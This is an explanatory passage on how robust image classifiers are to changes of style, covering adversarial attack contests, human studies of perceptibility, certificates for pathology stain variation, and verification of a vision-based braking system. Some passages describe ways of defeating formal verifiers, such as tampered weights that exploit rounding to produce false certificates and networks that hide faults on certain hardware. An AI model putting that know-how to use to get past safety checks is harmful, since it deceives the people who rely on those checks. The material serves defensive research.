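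The rule on abstention also means that a classifier could win the prize without withstanding changes of style. It could answer only for ordinary photographs and abstain on every woodcut, watercolour and foggy scene. Such a classifier would never give a wrong answer, but it would not satisfy f(x′) = y when the style changed. A test of that property would also have to count how often the classifier gives the right label in each style.

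*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest in which only attackers competed. About a hundred teams took part, and the finalists' programs altered 5,000 photographs that the teams had not seen. When an altered picture fooled the classifier, five people compared it with the original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. If it had, the picture scored nothing. Otherwise it earned up to one point, depending on how five people rated its visual quality.

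The winning team scored 2,210 points out of 5,000, although it had fooled the classifiers with 83% of its pictures in the previous round. The total doesn't show how many points it lost to changed meanings and how many to poor quality. The runner-up had the lowest success rate of the top five in both earlier rounds but scored 2,114, mainly because its pictures looked better. The contest isn't strong evidence about style because the winning entry made limited changes to pixel values instead of restyling the pictures.

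### Whether people notice the alteration

Many attacks come with the claim that people can't see the alteration. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested this claim for six of them. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example is stricter than Brown and colleagues', because it requires an original photograph x, which the classifier labels correctly, and an altered version x′ that meets three conditions:

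1. People most often give x′ the same label as x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label.
3. People's average rating of how real x′ looks is within a tolerance Δ of their average rating for unaltered pictures.

The study tested the third condition by asking each of 346 participants to rate 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Before starting, participants had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could recognise obvious alterations. The researchers also hid six attention checks among the pictures and excluded anyone who failed two or more.

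Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can find no difference between two sets of ratings either when the pictures look equally real or when the study is too small. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than a set tolerance and checks whether the data rule this out. The researchers set the tolerance at 0.2 points, based on how much the ratings of unaltered photographs had varied between samples of participants.

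All the attacks were run on the same 2,966 photographs and targeted the same ResNet-50, which had been trained to resist small pixel changes. The first three change colours, and the others use diffusion models.

| Attack | Pictures that fooled the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
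| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

None of the six passed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't by itself prove that two averages differ, but the smallest gap was 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance. The attack that people found hardest to spot, AdvPP, also fooled the network least often. It made people less sure about the unaltered pictures too, which received their lowest average rating in the AdvPP group.

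The participants knew that some pictures were altered and were looking for signs of it, so someone scrolling through photographs might notice less. The attacks may also have needed larger changes to fool the robust network than they would to fool a weaker one. Even so, the claim that these alterations are invisible did not hold in this study.

The automated scores were a poor substitute for human ratings. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one ranking, Natural Color Fool came first, although people rated its pictures lowest. Of 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original, even the most consistent rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rated at least 87% of the altered pictures negatively for four of the attacks, but 61% for ACA and only 29% for AdvPP. Rating a full set of pictures with GPT-4o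 would cost about $5, compared with about $293 for the human study, so the model may be useful for a first check.

### Why the label needs its own test

The participants judged whether a picture looked altered, not what it showed, so their ratings don't test the first condition. Everyone can see that a bright blue goldfinch has been altered, for example, but most people may still call it a goldfinch. Conversely, a photograph of a green banana convincingly recolored yellow could look untouched, but the correct label for a ripeness classifier would change.

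Whether a classifier withstands arbitrary changes of style depends only on whether it still gives the correct label. It should correctly label a woodcut of a goldfinch, even though the image obviously isn't a photograph. Whether people notice the alteration matters for other reasons, for example if an attacker has to get a picture past a human moderator as well as a classifier. The failure of all six attacks to look natural is therefore no reason to trust a classifier that must handle visible changes of style.

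The label test could also reduce the attacks' success rates. Fazlija and colleagues note that ACA makes entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. If people can no longer tell what the object is, the classifier hasn't made a mistake. Chen and colleagues' vote on meaning is closer to the right test, although their judges saw the original beside the altered picture. A judge who knows the original showed a hermit crab may see one in the altered picture when nobody else would. Asking people to label the altered picture on its own, with "no label" as an option, would avoid this.

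### Testing one feature at a time

An adversarial search may find a picture that fools the network without revealing what caused the failure. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, try to find the cause as well. They start from a written requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres in front of it in the same lane, and from pictures in which the network obeys it. A specialist lists features that shouldn't matter, such as the other vehicle's colour or the weather, and arranges them from general to specific. The test then runs in rounds:

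1. An image-editing diffusion model changes one feature of each picture and leaves the rest alone.
2. The network under test receives the edited pictures, and the program records every violation of the requirement.
3. A model that handles both images and text compares each failing picture with its original and describes what has changed.
4. The program groups similar descriptions, and the next round tests the most common ones separately.

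In one case, changing the colour of the vehicle in front caused failures, and later rounds traced many of them to particular colours. The network broke the requirement in 39.7% of the tests with a green vehicle and 11.3% of those with a blue one. The program also linked failures to teal, which wasn't on the original list. Combined changes could cause more failures than single ones. When the network was required not to steer left, it failed 29.1% of tests that changed only the lighting and 51.3% of those that changed both the lighting and a traffic-light pole.

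In automated checks, 93.4% of the edited pictures still met the condition in the requirement, such as a vehicle being close in front. On average, 16.3% of the tests exposed a failure, but this figure leaves out several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round had found no failures. It also isn't an estimate of how often the network fails on the road, because the tests aren't a random sample of traffic.

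Some of the failures may be false alarms. If 6.6% of the pictures no longer met the condition and the network failed on all of them, they would account for about 40% of the failures. That estimate is probably too high, since Mozumder and colleagues inspected some of the rejected pictures and found that they still met the condition. The network may also be reacting to traces of the editing instead of the colour green. Running the pictures through the editing model without changing the colour would help to show which of the two causes the failures.

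The tests involved a driving network, a rover's detector of people and traffic cones, and a network that finds rocks in pictures from Mars. An invented dust storm made the Mars network fail in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures. The same approach could test an ImageNet classifier by requiring it to label the object correctly. It can find styles that nobody listed in advance, but only if the editing model can produce them and the comparison model can describe them.

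### What a failed search supports

One misclassified picture is enough to refute a claim that a classifier withstands every change of style, provided people agree on the picture's correct label. If a search finds no such picture, the conclusion depends on how good the search was. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, the AdvPP attack failed against a ResNet-50 on 91.9% of the photographs, but Natural Color Fool failed against the same network on only 7.8% of the same photographs. The network would have seemed robust to a developer who had tested it only with AdvPP.

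The measured accuracy is more reliable if testers use several attacks and count a photograph as safe only when all of them fail. Each further attack can lower that figure but never raise it, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. For rotations of up to 30°, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of their test pictures, and their classifier got 37.8% right under attack. Apart from the certificates' small error probability, the true figure for those pictures lay between the two. There is no certified accuracy for arbitrary artistic styles, so even if every known attack fails on 90% of the pictures, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

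Developers can check how strong a search is by running it on a classifier with a planted fault. For example, they could alter a copy of the classifier to give wrong answers whenever a picture's average hue falls within a narrow band. If the search misses this fault, its failure to find faults in the original classifier is only weak evidence that the original has none. Finding the planted fault shows that the search can detect faults of that kind, but it could still miss a fault that appears only in woodcuts.

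## What a certificate is worth in a deployed system

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of tissue on glass slides. A laboratory stains each slice with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei bluish purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink, and a scanner then makes a digital image. Staining recipes and scanners differ between hospitals, so the same tumour can look pale in one hospital's images and dark in another's. These differences don't change the diagnosis, so they are changes of style, and a classifier that reads slides has to withstand them.

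### A certificate for stain strength

Stain strength follows a formula, so a classifier could have a certificate for it. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, restain slides digitally using the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption. For each colour channel of a pixel,

−ln(I/I₀) = h·s_H + e·s_E.

I is the pixel's value, I₀ the value for clear glass, h and e the amounts of the two stains, and s_H and s_E how strongly each stain absorbs that colour. (A small third term covers whatever the two stains don't explain.)

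Doubling the amount of a stain and then tripling it multiplies it by six, so the logarithms of the factors add. Changing stain strength is therefore an additive change, like changing brightness without clipping, and the smoothing certificate of Li and colleagues applies to it. In the slides that Schoenpflug and colleagues tested, measured hematoxylin strength ranged from 0.57 to 3.10 and eosin strength from 0.46 to 2.20. Moving a mid-range slide, with strengths of 1.4 and 1.0, to the ends of these ranges means multiplying or dividing its strengths by up to about 2.5 and 2.2. If the smoothed classifier varies the logarithm of each strength with a standard deviation of 0.52 and gives the same answer on at least 99% of the copies, the certificate covers all of both ranges.

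This hypothetical certificate applies to one slide and one network, and it assumes that the formula describes every difference in staining. Those conditions are harder to meet once other hospitals start using the classifier.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, trained seven classifiers to tell apart 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour and similar-looking conditions, using slides from a single English hospital. Six of the classifiers used a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of slides. The table shows the average accuracy over the 14 diagnoses, first on 280 other slides from that hospital and then on 813 slides mostly stained elsewhere. The same make of scanner digitized both sets.

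| Model | Same hospital | Many hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 (no foundation model) | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The two sets came from different patients, so harder cases may account for some of the loss. Schoenpflug and colleagues avoided this problem by digitally restaining the same slides in four ways. They tested 306 classifiers that predict a genetic feature of bowel tumours and measured each one's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive slide higher than a random negative one. The gap in AUC between a classifier's best and worst staining ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Only ten had both an AUC above 0.90 on the original slides and a gap below 0.03.

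These figures may understate the problem because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If paler staining lowered every score equally, the AUC would stay the same, but some positive slides would score below the threshold for a positive result. A certificate would cover this kind of failure because it concerns the final answer.

The effect of changing scanners depends heavily on the task and the model. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* tested networks that grade how abnormal cells look. On slides from a different scanner, the colour network's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderate abnormality and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severe abnormality. Grayscale networks also did worse on these slides for low and moderate abnormality, so colour can't have been the only difference between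 the scanners.

Other classifiers barely changed between scanners. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, the AUC for a lung-cancer biomarker was 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on three scanners. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), most slides received identical grades when scanned on three devices. Most of the rest moved by one grade, which rarely matters much clinically but would still violate a certificate that the output stays constant.

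### From test images to new slides

Researchers compute most certificates for single images in a test set. The resulting certified accuracy helps a hospital choose between classifiers, but it doesn't show whether the next patient's slide has a certificate. The system has to compute a new certificate for each slide to determine that.

Even then, nobody yet knows the correct label. Suppose a classifier certifies its labels for 830 of 1,000 test slides, and 800 of those labels are correct and 30 are wrong. Its certified accuracy is 80%, and 3.6% of its certified labels are wrong. In use, the certificates on the wrong labels look just like those on the correct ones, and the share of certified labels that are wrong may be higher at another hospital. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Position* that an image an attacker has already altered can have a certificate. They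 argue that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information. They also warn against showing certificates to outsiders, because an attacker can use them to learn where not to search.

That seems slightly too pessimistic for stain strength. A certificate for a dark slide can also cover the same slide at the laboratory's standard strength, as with unclipped brightness. The pathologist can then rule out dark staining as the cause of a wrong answer, but not other causes.

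Computing the certificate takes time. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), standard practice is to use 100,000 random copies with an error probability of 0.1%. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports about 200 seconds for 50,000 copies of one ImageNet picture on one graphics card, although its total of about a day for 1,000 pictures implies less than half that time per picture.

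A slide is also much larger than an ImageNet picture, so programs cut it into tiles. If the classifier reads 500 tiles, 100,000 copies of the slide require 50 million runs of the tile network. At the speeds above, that takes 1 to 2.5 days, and many pathology networks are slower. The stain certificate covers a modest range, so it needs far fewer copies. With 1,000 copies, of which at most one may get a different answer, the time falls to between 14 and 33 minutes. That may be acceptable for a difficult case, but it is slow for a laboratory with hundreds of slides a day.

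There are faster ways to certify classifiers against pixel noise. Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with calculations on the output probabilities, which cuts the computation nearly tenfold on standard test sets and makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. *RRISE* trains a second network to estimate the certified radius in a single run. Its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that obtained by sampling, but the initial training takes more computation than it saves until about 100,000 images have been certified.

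### The scanner, the file and the arithmetic

The stain formula describes a change to a finished image file, but a hospital stains the slide before the scanner focuses, corrects colours and compresses the file. Compression may discard faint detail in a pale slide, and strengthening the stain digitally can't restore it. A scan of a pale slide therefore differs slightly from a digitally lightened scan of a dark one, and the proof covers only the lightened scan. A pixel-distance certificate is unlikely to cover this difference, for the same reason that it has trouble covering the difference between generated and real images.

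The steps before the classifier can also fail. Schoenpflug and colleagues use a separate network to find the tissue on a slide, and restain the tiles only after that. Their measurements therefore leave out any tissue that this network would miss on a paler slide, and a certificate for the classifier alone doesn't cover such misses either. Testing can cover more of the process. *REET* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2022) provides a toolbox that tests pathology models under changes of staining, compression, focus and brightness, but it doesn't prove anything about the settings between those tested.

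Rounding errors can also make certificates false, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. In single precision, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1, because the computer can't store 16,777,217 exactly. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) demonstrated attacks that exploited rounding errors and succeeded up to 15% of the time against a certified neural network.

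Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated how much this matters in practice by testing a certifier whose own calculations are exact and formally verified. For three ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, a search of the certified test images found none.

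The result changed when Murray assumed that an adversary controls the network's weights. He added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps nearly cancel, but in rounded arithmetic they leave large errors. The altered network still recognised 98.33% of handwritten digits, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similar network trained on small colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

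An attacker can also hide a fault that appears only on certain computers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that change their behaviour depending on the precision or order of the calculations. The networks detect these differences much as the sum above distinguishes single from double precision. Every verifier tested in the paper missed the fault. Two hospitals with different hardware could therefore install the same certified network and get different answers.

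Rounding is a minor concern for a hospital that trusts its supplier, but a serious one if someone may have tampered with the weights. To account for rounding errors, Murray's certifier also calculates how far they can shift the outputs anywhere in the perturbation set, and requires a correspondingly larger margin. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates he had found, but so far it handles only simple, fully connected networks, which are unlike the ones that read slides. Smoothing avoids part of the problem because its theorem holds for any classifier, including one that rounds, but the program must still add the random changes accurately.

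### Retraining and random seeds

Retraining is the obvious response to poor results at other hospitals. When Chai and colleagues added 121 slides from other hospitals to the training data, accuracy on the many-hospital test set rose significantly for four of the seven models. Retraining the foundation models themselves can also make them less sensitive to style. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), it raised the average robustness index of ten such models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks.

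Retraining a network changes its weights, so its old certificates no longer apply. Its certified accuracy can also change a great deal, even if its ordinary accuracy barely changes. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST digits, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and other random choices. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracies was only 0.057 percentage points. When every pixel could change by up to 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of 100 test images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

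The figure is so large partly because Le and Cao chose radii at which certification starts to fail. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius a network can withstand, which is a quarter of one brightness step. The networks also had ordinary training, whereas most of the highest certified accuracies come from networks trained to be certifiable, which may vary less. Still, if a hospital requires a fixed radius, routine retraining could sharply reduce its certified share.

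Picking the best seed doesn't reliably solve this. On MNIST, networks with high certified accuracy on one half of the test images also had it on the other half, with correlations of at least 0.97. On pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. A seed that looks good on one hospital's slides may be mediocre on another's. The certificate for an individual image remains a valid proof, but only about the network that was checked, so the safest policy is to recompute certificates after every update.

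### Operating conditions and abstention

A proof about stain strength does not cover a scanner released next year. A developer can instead restrict the conditions under which the classifier may run. In automated driving, the written statement of these conditions is called the operational design domain. A similar statement for the slide classifier could list the permitted stains and scanner models and a range for each stain's strength.

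A program can then check each slide and pass it to a pathologist if it falls outside these conditions. The claim to prove becomes

for every x′ in S(x), the system rejects x′ or f(x′) = y.

This replaces "all styles" with "all accepted styles", which is much easier to guarantee. As in the bird-or-bicycle contest, though, the claim means little unless we also know what share of slides the system accepts.

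Schoenpflug and colleagues recommend that laboratories monitor their staining, work out the range in which a model performs reliably, and restain or rescan the outliers. A range based on their reference conditions would exclude some real slides, because those conditions covered angles between the two stain colours from 5.0° to 15.9°, while real slides reached 23.6°. The measurements can also be wrong, as when blood on a slide distorted the estimated stain colours and somebody had to adjust the settings by hand. A blurred slide with normal colours would also pass a check on stain colour and strength.

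A trained network could look for a wider range of problems, but it may fail when the style changes. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a quality check that recognises how a laboratory preserved the tissue. It was right for 89% of slides from its own hospital, but for only 56% and 50% at two hospitals with other makes of scanner. The AUC was still 0.72 at both, so part of the failure may come from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. A detector of unfamiliar styles could degrade in the same way if it were trained on one hospital's slides, although this program wasn't designed for that task.

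There is also a theoretical reason to doubt detectors that claim to stop every attack. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them*, shows how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier. Suppose a system accepts every original image and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance r. A new classifier can then work as follows:

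1. Given an image z, search all images within r/2 of z for one that the system accepts.
2. Return the system's label for that image.

If z is within r/2 of an original image x, the search always succeeds, because x itself is a candidate. Any image the search finds is within r/2 + r/2 = r of x, so that image's label is correct. The new classifier therefore withstands every change up to r/2 without rejecting anything. Tramèr applied this argument to 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known, which suggests that those claims were too strong.

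The search may take an impossibly long time, so the theorem doesn't show that a practical classifier exists. The theorem also requires a distance in which two steps of r/2 never add up to more than r. Stain strength has such a distance, and with only two settings the search is feasible, so a detector that withstands any fourfold change in strength could be turned into a classifier that withstands any twofold change. Arbitrary styles have no agreed distance, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. And because it concerns worst-case changes, it doesn't rule out a detector that reliably detects an ordinary new scanner.

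### Verifying a whole control system

A pathologist can review a slide before anyone acts on it, but a car approaching an obstacle has no time for a second opinion. An occasional error in reading an image may not matter in such a system, as long as the car stops in time. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to prove that a car with an emergency brake will do so.

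A generative network takes the place of the camera. It receives the distance to the obstacle and the height of the sun, and produces a 32 × 32 pixel picture. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and a third uses that estimate and the true speed to decide how hard to brake. The verifier follows this loop in steps of a twentieth of a second. At each step it accounts for every picture the generator can produce with the sun anywhere from the horizon to directly overhead.

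Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For the colour version, they proved that the car always stops in time from 4,677 cells and found a crash in 3,498. The other 1,825 were unresolved, nearly all because the program had not yet reached them. The computation took 550 hours on high-end graphics processors. Most of the crashes are poor evidence about the networks, because a rough calculation from the published braking force shows that even full braking from the start could not prevent a crash in about 3,150 cells.

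Each proof covers many successive pictures and the car's motion as well as the classifier's answers. Its assumption about lighting is conservative, because the sun can jump to a new height at every step. But the sun's height is the only change of style in the colour version, so the proof does not cover rain or fog.

The proof also holds only for the generator's pictures. Their average error on test frames from a driving simulator was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 brightness steps. This equals an L2 distance of about 6.5 for a colour picture of this size, far beyond what pixel certificates can cover. The generator was more faithful than the one it replaced, which makes the result more informative, but Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee links it to a camera. They also had to replace the original distance-estimating network with one that was easier to verify,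 and the replacement's average error was more than twice as large.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should address where appropriate, but it doesn't require a formal proof or mention changes of style. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which would normally include diagnostic software.

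The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to the subject, because it describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It helps developers who choose to produce a proof but doesn't require one. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operational design domain and show that the system is stable and robust within it. The agency treats formal methods as one possible way to show this. For a camera, the domain would have to include lighting and weather, so the guidance covers changes of style through the conditions that the developer lists.

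In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for testing under clinically relevant conditions, including the inputs that the device measures, for monitoring after release, and for controlling the risks of retraining. They don't name stains or scanners, but both fall naturally under the measured inputs. A developer can follow the principles with well-designed tests and no certificate.
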